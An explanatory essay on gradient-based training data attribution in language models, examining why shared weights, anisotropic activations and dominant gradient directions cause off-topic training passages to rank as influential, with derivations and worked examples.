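# Why shared weights make gradient similarity surface irrelevant training examples

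## What gradient similarity measures, and what makes a result irrelevant

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by how much it contributed to a given output. For large language models, a common way to do this is to compare gradients, the vectors used to update the model's weights during training, and list the examples whose gradients best match the output's. Many of the listed examples look relevant, but some do not. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter model the prompt "Cadillac was formed in the city of", which the model correctly completed with "Detroit". The paper then ranked all 365 million passages of the model's training text by their influence on that answer. The top passage was a notice for a podcast about comics and games that mentioned neither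 cars nor Detroit.

Such results are uncommon. For facts that appear between a hundred and a thousand times in the training text, close to 40% of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of a name in it. Roughly a fifth had no obvious link, and Chang and colleagues describe entirely irrelevant results as a "relatively small number" of cases. They ranked passages with TrackStar, which already corrects the raw gradients in several ways, so the podcast notice ranked highly despite those corrections. They suspect that such results arise because a passage's gradient adds up over all its words, so a long or repetitive page can score highly from many faintly relevant lines. That may well be right for long pages, but the podcast notice is only a few short sentences, so its score probably has some other cause.

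### From one training step to a score

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to compute the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so it is higher when the model predicts them badly. The loss gradient is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent trains the model by subtracting from each weight its gradient entry multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. The query is the output that someone wants to explain, and it has a loss and a loss gradient like any training example.

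Write $\theta$ for the weights, $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a training example $z$, $L(q,\theta)$ for the loss on the query and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One step of gradient descent on $z$ moves the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

If the step is small, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement:

$$L(q,\theta') - L(q,\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) \;=\; -\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

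The last expression contains the gradient dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. If it is positive, training on $z$ makes the query's output more likely, and $z$ is called a proponent of that output. If it is negative, $z$ is an opponent. The formula depends only on how training on each text would change the weights, and has no term for what the texts are about.

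The approximation works well for single updates. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan, 2020) tested it on a small network of about 240,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each update had a correlation of 0.978.

To cover a whole training run, they start from an ideal quantity: add up the fall in the query's loss at every step that used $z$. If each step uses one example, these amounts, summed over the entire training set, equal exactly the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Computing them would mean replaying the run for every query, so their method, TracIn, uses checkpoints instead, copies of the weights that engineers save at intervals:

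$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\eta_i$ are the weights and learning rate at checkpoint $i$. Later work often keeps only the final checkpoint, which leaves the plain dot product.

Influence functions come from a different thought experiment. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, suppose that training has reached the minimum of the average loss. They then give $z$ slightly more weight in that average, let the weights settle at the new minimum, and work out how the query's loss responds. With the sign set so that proponents score positive (Koh and Liang use the opposite one), the result is

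$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Moving the weights in a sharply curved direction makes the model fit other examples much worse, so the inverse Hessian shrinks that direction's contribution to the score. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

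"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" gives the example of a simple classifier that tells the digit 1 from the digit 7. In this model, an image's gradient is its pixel values times a number whose sign depends on the label. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every 7 counts as helpful to every other 7. With the Hessian, many 7s turn out to be harmful, since training on one oddly drawn 7 can make the model less sure that another image is a 7.

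The plain dot product is therefore an influence function with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out. The real Hessian is hard to use because it has as many rows and columns as the model has weights and, since training usually stops short of a minimum, may not have a usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to substitute an approximation and add a small constant to its diagonal so that the inverse exists.

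Gradient cosine makes a simpler correction. It divides out the lengths of the two gradients and keeps only the angle between them:

$$\cos(z,q) = \frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(q,\theta)\rVert}.$$

A made-up model with two weights shows how much the scores can disagree. The query's gradient is (3, 1), and the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the second weight as along the first.

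| Score | Example A, gradient (2, −1) | Example B, gradient (0, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 5 | 20 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Influence function | 5.99 | 0.20 |

B ranks first by dot product because its gradient is long, but A ranks first on the other two scores. The choice of score can therefore change which example ranks first, even when the model and data stay the same.

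### Two standards of relevance

The podcast notice could be called irrelevant in two senses. An example is causally relevant if adding it to the training set or removing it would change the output. An example is semantically relevant if a reader who saw it next to the query would recognise the connection, usually because it states the fact or is about the same subject.

An example can meet only the causal standard. Suppose the prompt is "Cadillac was formed in", which could just as easily be completed with a year as with a city. Suppose also that only one page in the training text, a history of a Norwegian chess club, follows "was formed in" with a town. The model answers "Detroit" if it was trained with that page and "1902" if it was trained without it. The answer depends on the page, even though nobody researching Cadillac would pick it as a source.

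Conversely, a training example can support an answer without affecting the model's output. Suppose a blog post states outright that Cadillac began in Detroit, and forty thousand other pages in the training set say the same. Any reader would accept the post as support for the answer, but training without it would leave the model's output unchanged.

Researchers have made this distinction under different names. Chang and colleagues contrast "influence" with "attribution", which they reserve for passages that entail the fact. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate contributive sources, which shaped the output, from corroborative ones, which support it and need not be in the training data. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set two similar requirements: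 an explanation should be faithful to how the model works and plausible to the person reading it. In their example of an implausible explanation, a model justifies calling an image a cat by pointing to a similar image of a dog. They argue that users who see such explanations may stop trusting correct predictions.

Researchers disagree over how much the semantic standard should count. Worledge and colleagues regard influential but off-topic sources as a shortcoming for many uses, since someone tracing misinformation needs to find the documents that contain it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite position, that attribution "seeks causal influence rather than lexical similarity". The right standard depends on the job, but the causal one has a better claim to be the standard that gradient methods must meet, because finding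 the passages that produced an answer takes a method that depends on the model, while an ordinary search engine can find passages that support it.

### The retraining test

To test causal relevance directly, researchers remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model on the rest and measure how the output changes. That change means little by itself, so they compare it with the change from removing the same number of examples chosen at random or by another method.

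Park, Georgiev and colleagues ran this test in *TRAK* (2023), using a small language model that had learned facts from encyclopedia abstracts. They compared TRAK, a gradient method with its own curvature correction, with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. BM25 ranked abstracts that state the fact in question much higher, scoring 0.77 against TRAK's 0.42 on a scale where 1 means that such an abstract always comes first. But when the model was retrained without each method's top abstracts, accuracy fell by 34% for TRAK and 10% for BM25, averaged over 50 queries and eight models. Removing the abstracts that annotators had marked as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%.

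Errors in the annotations may account for part of that gap. Park and colleagues also suggest that the model combines facts from separate texts or picks up sentence patterns. For example, an abstract containing "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it say that someone from Korea is Korean, but a reader checking sources for the answer about Korea would reject that abstract as irrelevant.

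Removing examples in groups matters because when two passages state the same fact, a model can still learn it from one if the other is removed. Testing them one at a time would find that neither had any effect. Removing even a small group can change a prediction. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues estimated the smallest number of training images that would have to be removed for an image classifier to get each of 300 test images wrong. For over a quarter of the test images, the estimate was fewer than 100 of the 50,000 training images.

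The effect of removing a single example is also hard to measure because training is noisy. Two runs on identical data give different models if the order of the examples or the starting weights differ, and this variation can hide the effect of one missing example. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found a correlation near zero between the predicted and actual effects of single removals until it averaged over many runs. Doing that many runs takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a modest language model from 2019, 2,550 times to test the removal of 50 examples from a small training set.

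Retraining is not feasible for a model that cost millions to train once. Chang and colleagues instead use the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the query's answer rises after the finished model takes one more training step on a retrieved passage. This takes little compute, but it is weaker evidence than retraining because it measures the effect of one extra step, which the gradient dot product already estimates.

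Another way around this problem is to plant facts with a known source. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented functions that always return the same value, so the model could learn a function's value only from the documents describing it. They also added decoys that copy the query's wording but concern a different function, and they count a method as failing if it ranks the decoys highly. This doesn't fully settle which documents influenced the output, because a decoy might still teach the model how to respond to that wording.

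A high score does not guarantee that an example passes the test, even when the score is a full influence function. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that encourage or discourage four language models from declining unanswerable questions. They then retrained the models after either deleting the selected examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubling their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Yet rewriting the answers in those same examples changed the models' behaviour far more than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen ones. So the ranking identified examples that could influence the behaviour, but the scores did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

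That makes any single odd result hard to judge. If removing a high-scoring example and others like it doesn't change the output, across enough runs to rule out noise, the high score was an error. If the output changes, the example mattered, however strange it looks. Chang and colleagues could not run that test on the podcast notice, or on a passage about Gerlaw City, "named after Robert Gerlaw", which ranked top for the query that Disneyland takes its name from Walt Disney. The Gerlaw passage might have helped because it follows the same pattern as the query, while the podcast notice has no such obvious link to its query. Without the test, we can't tell whether either high score is a mistake in the method or a sign that the model really learned something from the text.

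## How shared weights make the gradients of unrelated examples overlap

The podcast notice and the Cadillac prompt can have matching gradients because the model processes both with the same weights. Weights are "shared" when many or all examples use and update them, as is usual. If each example had its own weights, no two examples' gradients would have non-zero entries in the same places, so their dot product would be zero.

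Two narrower practices have similar names, and both add to the overlap. One is weight tying, in which a language model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn its final vector into a score for each possible next token. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma among the models that do this, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among those that keep the two matrices separate. The other is reusing weights across positions. An image network slides one small filter over every part of a picture, and a transformer, the design behind today's language models, applies the same layers to every token in a text.

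### The two factors in a gradient dot product

Most of a transformer's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers, its input activations $a$, and multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$ to produce its outputs $s = Wa$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, then works backwards from the loss and assigns each output $s_i$ an error signal $d_i$, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that output rises. Increasing the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount raises $s_i$ by $a_j$ times that amount, so

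$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = d_i\,a_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L = d\,a^{\top}.$$

This is an outer product, a table that holds every entry of $d$ multiplied by every entry of $a$. A second example has its own error signal $d'$ and activations $a'$. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives

$$\sum_{i,j} d_i a_j\, d'_i a'_j \;=\; \Big(\sum_i d_i d'_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j a_j a'_j\Big) \;=\; (d\cdot d')\,(a\cdot a').$$

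The overlap in one layer is an error factor times an activation factor, and the overlap in the whole network is the sum of these products over the layers. Within a layer, the gradient cosine is likewise the cosine of the two error signals times the cosine of the two activation vectors.

The identity saves memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it replaces a dot product over 16.8 million weights with two over 4,096 numbers each. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which scores examples during training, uses it for this reason. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the approach to a different training algorithm and calls the second factor "activation correlation".

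Unrelated examples can easily receive high similarity scores. Suppose a layer has three inputs and one output, and two unrelated texts produce the activations (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and each has length √6, so their cosine is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the layer has one output, each text's error signal is a single number, and its gradient is that number times its activations. If the errors are 0.5 and 0.2, the gradients are (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2), and their cosine is also 0.83. If one error changes sign, the cosine becomes −0.83.

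The activations in this example are all positive, as they often are in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Like the pixel values in Koh and Liang's digit example, activations that are never negative cannot point in opposite directions, and they are at right angles only if no input is active for both examples. If a wide layer receives the ReLU of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the cosine between two independent activation vectors is about 0.32, whereas it would be close to zero without the ReLU. The activation factor in such a layer is therefore positive for almost any pair of examples, and the sign of the overlap depends on the errors.

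In a language model's final layer, the error signal is the list of probabilities the model gave to every token, with 1 subtracted for the token that actually came next. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this simple form to build a more efficient attribution method. Two errors agree strongly if the same token came next in both texts and the model had not expected it. They also agree a little wherever the model wrongly gave some probability to the same token. The errors of two passages on different subjects can therefore agree because an unexpected comma comes next in both.

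Ran and colleagues illustrate the problem by ranking seven short texts against the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket." When they compared errors token by token, "Cat food, blanket orders" ranked above "Feline dozing on coverlet", which means nearly the same as the query but shares almost none of its words. When they instead compared the errors through the model's token vectors, which lets related words partly match, the paraphrase rose from sixth place to fourth, ahead of "Cat food, blanket orders".

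### How long passages accumulate weak matches

A text passes through each layer once per token, and its gradient is the sum of the outer products from all those positions. Write $d_t$ and $a_t$ for the error signal and activations at position $t$ of the training passage, and $d'_u$ and $a'_u$ for those at position $u$ of the query. The overlap in one layer becomes

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{u} (d_t\cdot d'_u)\,(a_t\cdot a'_u).$$

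The sum has one term for every pairing of a position in the passage with a position in the query, so a ten-token query and a thousand-token page produce 10,000 terms. Suppose a short passage states the fact in question and has one strong match that contributes 5, while its other terms sum to zero. If the terms for the long page average only 0.001, they add up to 10, and the page ranks first even though it has no strong match.

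This only happens if the weak matches mostly have the same sign. If each term were equally likely to be 0.001 or −0.001, independently of the others, the total for the page would typically be about 0.1. Repetition can produce matching signs, because a line that slightly supports the query does so each time it appears. The total grows more slowly than the number of copies, since a model usually makes smaller errors on later copies. Chang and colleagues suspected long, repetitive pages, which could reach the top of a ranking in this way.

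The problem can also arise within a single sentence. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) point out in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that an unimportant word with a small gradient can dominate a score by occurring many times. One version of their method often removes such words by keeping only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text.

For image networks, *There and Back Again* (2020) similarly writes a filter's gradient as a sum of outer products over all the places where the network applies the filter. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) notes that the filter's updates therefore lie in the space spanned by the image patches it has processed. A patch of plain sky in one photograph can then contribute to a match with a patch of plain wall in another.

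### What two examples need to have in common

The formula also covers weights outside the linear layers' matrices, given the right choice of input activation. A bias is a number that a layer adds to an output regardless of the input, so its input activation is always 1. An embedding row is the vector that represents one token when it enters the model. Its input activation is 1 where that token appears and 0 elsewhere.

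| Weight | Input activation | Overlap between two examples | What they need in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Always 1 | $d\cdot d'$ | Errors that agree |
| Dense inner layer | Features computed from the text | $(d\cdot d')(a\cdot a')$ | Errors that agree and similar features |
| Embedding row | 1 if the token is present, otherwise 0 | $d\cdot d'$ if both contain the token, otherwise 0 | The token, and a similar effect on the loss |

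Biases are the least selective parameters, because nearly every example updates them and the input's content doesn't directly affect how well two gradients match. A dense inner layer is more selective, but its features may be very general. Yeh and colleagues describe the later layers of a classifier as containing "shared logic", and found that different examples' gradients were more alike there than in the early layers.

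Embedding rows are much more selective. Their gradients depend on how the text uses a word as well as on whether the word appears, because the error signal has passed back through every later layer. Yeh and colleagues looked at the word "not" in a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Two examples that used it in similar negations, "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", had a gradient similarity of 0.34 for that word. The similarity between the first example and one that used "not only ... but" was −0.05.

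The word that produces the match can also change with the query. In the same paper, a training comment contained both "lazy" and "end it". For one test comment, "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of a total score of −9.2, and for another, "end" accounted for −3.12 of −3.45. The scores are negative because the training comment was labeled "non-toxic" and both test comments were toxic. A reader can check such a match by looking at the words, which is much harder for a match in an inner layer.

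Embedding rows can still match texts on different subjects, since most English passages contain "the" and a full stop. Many models also add start and end tokens to every input, though these tokens don't always add noise. Yeh and colleagues compared "I don't like him" with "She doesn't love to read", which share no words. The start and end tokens alone gave a similarity of 1.15. For a sentence pair about learning the piano, the figure was −0.05.

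With weight tying, every example updates every row of the embedding matrix, including the rows for tokens it doesn't contain. This is because each row also produces the score for its token in the final layer, and the model gives every token at least a tiny probability at every position. Lopardo and colleagues found that the gradient from the output side is much bigger than the gradient from the input side early in training, so the effect may be large then.

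### Overlap and generalisation

Overlap should be informative, since a network generalises by sharing weights. If learning from one example didn't change the model's response to others, the model could only memorise. Overlap between unlike examples is therefore not a fault in itself.

*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where overlap between unlike examples is useful. The researchers had a few demonstrations of a new task and wanted to choose, from a large stock of demonstrations of other tasks, the ones that would most help a robot control model. Their method scores each old demonstration by the similarity of its activations to the new task's, multiplied by the agreement between the errors. For the task of putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, 15 of the 45 demonstrations it selected showed a drawer being closed in a different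 kitchen. These share the closing movement, although they look like poor matches. With 50 selected demonstrations per task, robots succeeded in 37.8% of trials, compared with 33.0% for random selection.

They also tested the two factors separately by taking one training step on each of four samples. In the first pair, one sample's activations were more similar to the new task's (0.72 against 0.54), but its error pointed in the opposite direction to the new task's, and training on it raised the new task's loss by 12%. Training on the other sample, whose error pointed in the same direction as the new task's, lowered the loss by 18%. The second pair showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Although four samples are not many, the results match the formula's prediction that similar activations make an example influential and the errors determine whether it helps or harms.

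How much gradient overlap reveals about content depends on which distinctions the model was trained to make. Hanawa and colleagues found that the training image with the highest gradient cosine belonged to the same class as the query 99.6% of the time. This is probably largely due to the error factor, because the errors of images with the same label tend to agree. To test for finer distinctions, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, so that cats and trucks, for example, might have the same label. The top image then came from the same original class only 75.3% of the time, so about a quarter of the top matches were a different kind of object. The gradients still carried a good deal of information about content, since picking at random within the correct merged class would succeed only about 20% of the time if there were ten original classes.

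Two examples whose gradients have a large positive overlap push the same weights in similar directions, but they don't necessarily share a topic. The features active in both may represent a subject, a sentence pattern, or a position in the text.

### Uneven activations in transformers

The argument about ReLU does not apply directly to most transformer layers, because their inputs can be negative. But transformer activations are often anisotropic, meaning that they heavily favour some directions, so even unrelated activations can have high cosines. These can be far above 0.04, the approximate size of a typical cosine between random vectors with 768 entries and no preferred direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that the anisotropy comes from self-attention, the mechanism that combines information across tokens, and not only from the training text.

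In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced much of the effect to a few "rogue dimensions", single entries of the activation vector with unusual values. They measured how much each entry contributed to the average cosine between 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four models. In one layer of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single entry out of 768 supplied more than 99% of it. In XLNet's final layer, one entry averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That one entry adds about 180² = 32,400 to a typical token's dot product with itself, and the other 767 together add only about 460. So even a perfect match on all the other entries would raise the activation factor by little more than 1%.

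In gradients, a large, nearly constant activation entry acts like the fixed input to a bias. It makes the activation factor almost the same for every pair, so the error factor alone determines which examples rank highest in that layer. If the large entry varies, it can determine the ranking itself. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one entry from XLNet's final layer, the cosines computed from the remaining 767 explained only 3% of the variation in the original cosines. The dominant entries varied with punctuation and position in the text, and were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions.

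The largest activations vary widely in size across newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no higher than about 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracted the average activation and found that the largest entry then accounted for an average of 9% of the variance and the top five for 19%. The subtraction removes any constant part, so these figures are not directly comparable with XLNet's. Many newer models also rescale activations before passing them to each layer, which can reduce the effect of a very large entry on the weight gradients.

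Large entries may also carry useful information. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) found that the entries with the largest activations on text from a given field were often necessary for the model to perform well in that field. A method that suppressed all large entries could remove part of the topical signal along with the overlap from punctuation.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on gradients. It identified the directions in which activations varied most in ten language models and measured the squared size of the gradient along them. Early in training, this was often at least ten times the squared size along the same number of other directions. The ratio usually fell later in training, as in the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, where it went from 21 to 2.3. This matters for methods such as TracIn that add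 up scores from several checkpoints, because gradients are most concentrated in a few directions at the early checkpoints.

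## Dominant gradient directions and when they change a ranking

Gradients that concentrate in a few directions overlap regardless of what the examples are about. This overlap can make irrelevant training examples rank highly, but only if some training gradients contain more of the shared direction than others. If they all contain the same amount, the direction adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, however large that amount is.

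### The neural tangent kernel

Theoretical work on common directions usually starts from output gradients. The outputs here are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible answer, such as each class of image or each next token, before it turns them into probabilities. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of answer $k$ on input $x$. The loss gradient of an example $z$ is a sum of output gradients, each multiplied by the model's error on that answer:

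$$\nabla L(z) = \sum_k e_k(z)\,\nabla f_k(z), \qquad e_k(z) = p_k(z) - y_k(z).$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to answer $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the matrix of dot products between the output gradients of every pair of examples, $\Theta = J^{\top}J$, where each column of $J$ is one output gradient. Reversing the order of the product and dividing by the number of examples $N$ gives the Fisher information matrix for a squared-error loss, $F = JJ^{\top}/N$. This matrix has one row and one column per weight, and it measures how large the output gradients are, on average, along each direction in weight space.

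The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from the factor $N$. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. If $v$ is an eigenvector of the NTK with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$F(Jv) = \tfrac{1}{N}\,J\,(J^{\top}J\,v) = \tfrac{\lambda}{N}\,(Jv),$$

so $Jv$ is an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix. The vector $v$ has one number per example (or per example and answer, if there are several answers), while $Jv$ is a direction in weight space. A pattern across examples therefore corresponds to a direction that their gradients share.

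A modest overlap between gradients can produce a very large eigenvalue if many examples share it. Suppose a model has one output and 1,000 examples, each output gradient has length 1, and the dot product between any two of them is 0.3. The NTK then has one eigenvalue of 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.7. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue has the same entry for every example, so the matching direction in weight space is that of the mean output gradient. This eigenvalue is about 430 times as large as the others, although the mean direction makes up only 30% of each gradient's squared length.

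### Wide networks with random weights

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, calculated these eigenvalues for untrained networks with random weights. They assume that the layers are very wide and that each input is a list of independent random numbers, so no two inputs share any content. They also assume that the network has biases, or an activation function whose average output is not zero when its input follows a bell curve centred on zero. ReLU and many other common functions meet this condition.

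Most eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are then close to zero, but a few are huge. There are as many of these outliers as the network has outputs, and their size is roughly

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{\alpha M}{N}\,\bigl[\kappa_1 + (N-1)\,\kappa_2\bigr].$$

Here $M$ is the width of the layers and $\alpha$ depends on their relative sizes. The constant $\kappa_1$ measures the overlap of an output gradient with itself, and $\kappa_2$ the overlap between the gradients of two different inputs. This is the sum from the simple case, 1 + 999 × 0.3, divided by the number of examples.

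The constant $\kappa_2$ is a sum over layers of an activation factor times an error factor, as in any gradient dot product, except that the backward signals start from an output instead of the loss. The inputs have zero overlap, but biases or non-zero average activations make the activations overlap in later layers. If the network has neither, $\kappa_2$ is zero and the outliers may disappear.

A companion paper, *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019), identified the directions behind the outliers. For each output, the direction is the mean of that output's gradient over all the examples. This suggests subtracting from each output its average over the examples, which also subtracts the mean from each output gradient. In simulations with as many examples as units per layer, the largest eigenvalue then stopped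 growing with network width. If the number of examples stays fixed while the network gets wider, the theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue still grows, because the parts of the gradients that differ between examples also get longer.

Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages over many examples, so it includes this subtraction if the network applies it to the final layer. Layer normalisation rescales each example separately, so it never subtracts an average over examples. Karakida and colleagues show that it leaves the outliers in place. Transformers generally use layer normalisation or a variant of it, so their design gives no reason to expect the common directions to disappear by themselves.

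Classifiers and language models also apply softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The Fisher matrix for such a model weights each example's output gradients by a matrix with entries $p_k(1-p_k)$ on its diagonal and $-p_k p_{k'}$ elsewhere. These weights differ between examples and outputs, and Karakida and colleagues found that this spreads the outliers over a range of sizes. The number of outliers still equals the number of outputs.

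The weights also shrink as the model becomes confident. With two possible answers, the extra matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one answer a probability of 99%. When Karakida and colleagues trained a very wide network with two outputs, the largest eigenvalue of the softmax version fell towards zero, while the plain version's largest eigenvalue hardly changed. The output gradients still had common directions, but these had less and less effect on the model's probabilities.

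### When a common direction changes the order

To see what this does to a ranking, let $m$ be a vector of length 1 along the common direction. Any gradient can then be split into a multiple of $m$ and a remainder at right angles to it, so that $g_i = c_i\,m + r_i$ for training example $i$ and $g_q = c_q\,m + r_q$ for the query. The products of $m$ with the remainders are zero, which leaves

$$g_q\cdot g_i = c_q c_i + r_q\cdot r_i.$$

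If $c_i$ is the same for every training example, the first term adds the same number to every score and the ranking stays as it was. The order changes only if $c_i$ varies enough. Suppose the remainders favour example $i$ over example $j$. The common direction puts $j$ first if

$$c_q\,(c_j - c_i) > r_q\cdot(r_i - r_j).$$

In the idealised networks of Karakida and colleagues, the output gradients of any two different inputs overlap by nearly the same amount. Their theory therefore predicts a huge common direction that would barely change a ranking by those gradients. Gradients from real examples vary more, and normalising them can add further variation.

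The following made-up example shows both effects. The first of three coordinates is the common direction, and the query's gradient is (3, 1, 0).

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product without coordinate 1 | Cosine without coordinate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Generic | (1, 0, 0.1) | 3 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | (5, 0, 2) | 15 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

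Only the related example has anything in common with the query apart from coordinate 1. The large example still has the highest dot product, because its common component is 5 and that of the other two examples is 1. Coordinate 1 therefore adds 3 to the scores of both the related and generic examples, so the related example stays ahead of the generic one.

Gradient cosine removes the advantage of longer gradients, but it moves the related example from second place to last. After each gradient is scaled to length 1, its common component is $c_i/\lVert g_i\rVert$, which is 0.58 for the related example, 0.93 for the large one and nearly 1 for the generic one. The related example ranks last because part of its gradient is specific to it. The generic example has the highest cosine because its gradient lies almost entirely along the common direction. Removing coordinate 1 puts the related example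 first on either measure.

The term $c_q c_i$ ranks the training examples identically for every query with a positive $c_q$, so if it dominates, the same few examples come up repeatedly. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, studied this pattern in models that generate music. They trained the models further on 30,000 ten-second clips and scored every clip against 480 generated pieces, using six attribution methods and three variants. In every case, part of the scores was common to all the generated pieces. They separated this part by subtracting each clip's average score over all the pieces.

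For the plain dot product, a clip's average score over many queries is the average of $g_q\cdot g_i$, which equals $\bar g\cdot g_i$, where $\bar g$ is the mean query gradient. Subtracting this average therefore gives the same result as subtracting $\bar g$ from every query's gradient. Han and colleagues first put the scores for each generated piece on a common scale, which only turns $\bar g$ into a weighted mean and adds a constant that doesn't affect the order.

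The part they subtract can reflect real influence on the model. When Han and colleagues removed the clips with the highest average scores and retrained, the results indicated that this affected the model's behaviour in general. Such clips can affect nearly every output without helping to explain why one output differs from another. The common part might therefore be worth keeping when dividing royalties, but not when looking for the source of a particular melody.

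### Why subtracting the average loss gradient may do nothing

Attribution methods usually compare loss gradients, which depend on the model's error on each example. At a minimum of the average training loss, the loss gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, since otherwise a small step could still lower the loss. They therefore can't all have a positive component along the same direction. This is a derivation, not an experimental finding.

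Suppose a model has one output, and the output gradient of every training example has a component of 2 along $m$. The loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the error, so four examples with errors of 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.4 have loss gradients with components of 1, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.8 along $m$. These components cancel, so the average loss gradient has no component along $m$. Subtracting the average therefore leaves each gradient with the same large component along $m$, whose sign depends on the error.

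It also makes the ranking worse. The loss gradients have different components along $m$ because the errors differ, which meets the condition for harm. The output gradients all had the same component, which would have been harmless. If the query has an output component of 2 and an error of 0.5, the common direction adds 1 and 0.6 to the first two scores and subtracts 0.8 from each of the others. This favours examples on which the model's error had the same sign as its error on the query, whatever the examples are about.

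In a language model, each token has its own score and so its own common direction. Suppose a token comes next at 4% of positions in the training text, and the model gives it an average probability of 28% at those positions and 3% everywhere else. The errors are then −0.72 and 0.03, and their average over all positions is zero. The product of the errors at two positions is about 0.52 if the token came next at both, about −0.02 if it came next at only one, and close to zero if it came next at neither. So although every output gradient for that token shares the common direction, it makes two loss gradients similar mainly when the token came next in both texts. Such a match looks irrelevant when the token is a comma, but may be exactly what a reader wants when it is "Detroit".

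The derivation has limits because training often stops before a minimum, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, leaves a small average gradient even at the end. It also covers only the average over the training set. If the queries are all answers that the model itself produced, the error on each answer token is negative, and the mean query gradient can be far from zero. Subtracting the mean query gradient may therefore help even when subtracting the mean training gradient does not.

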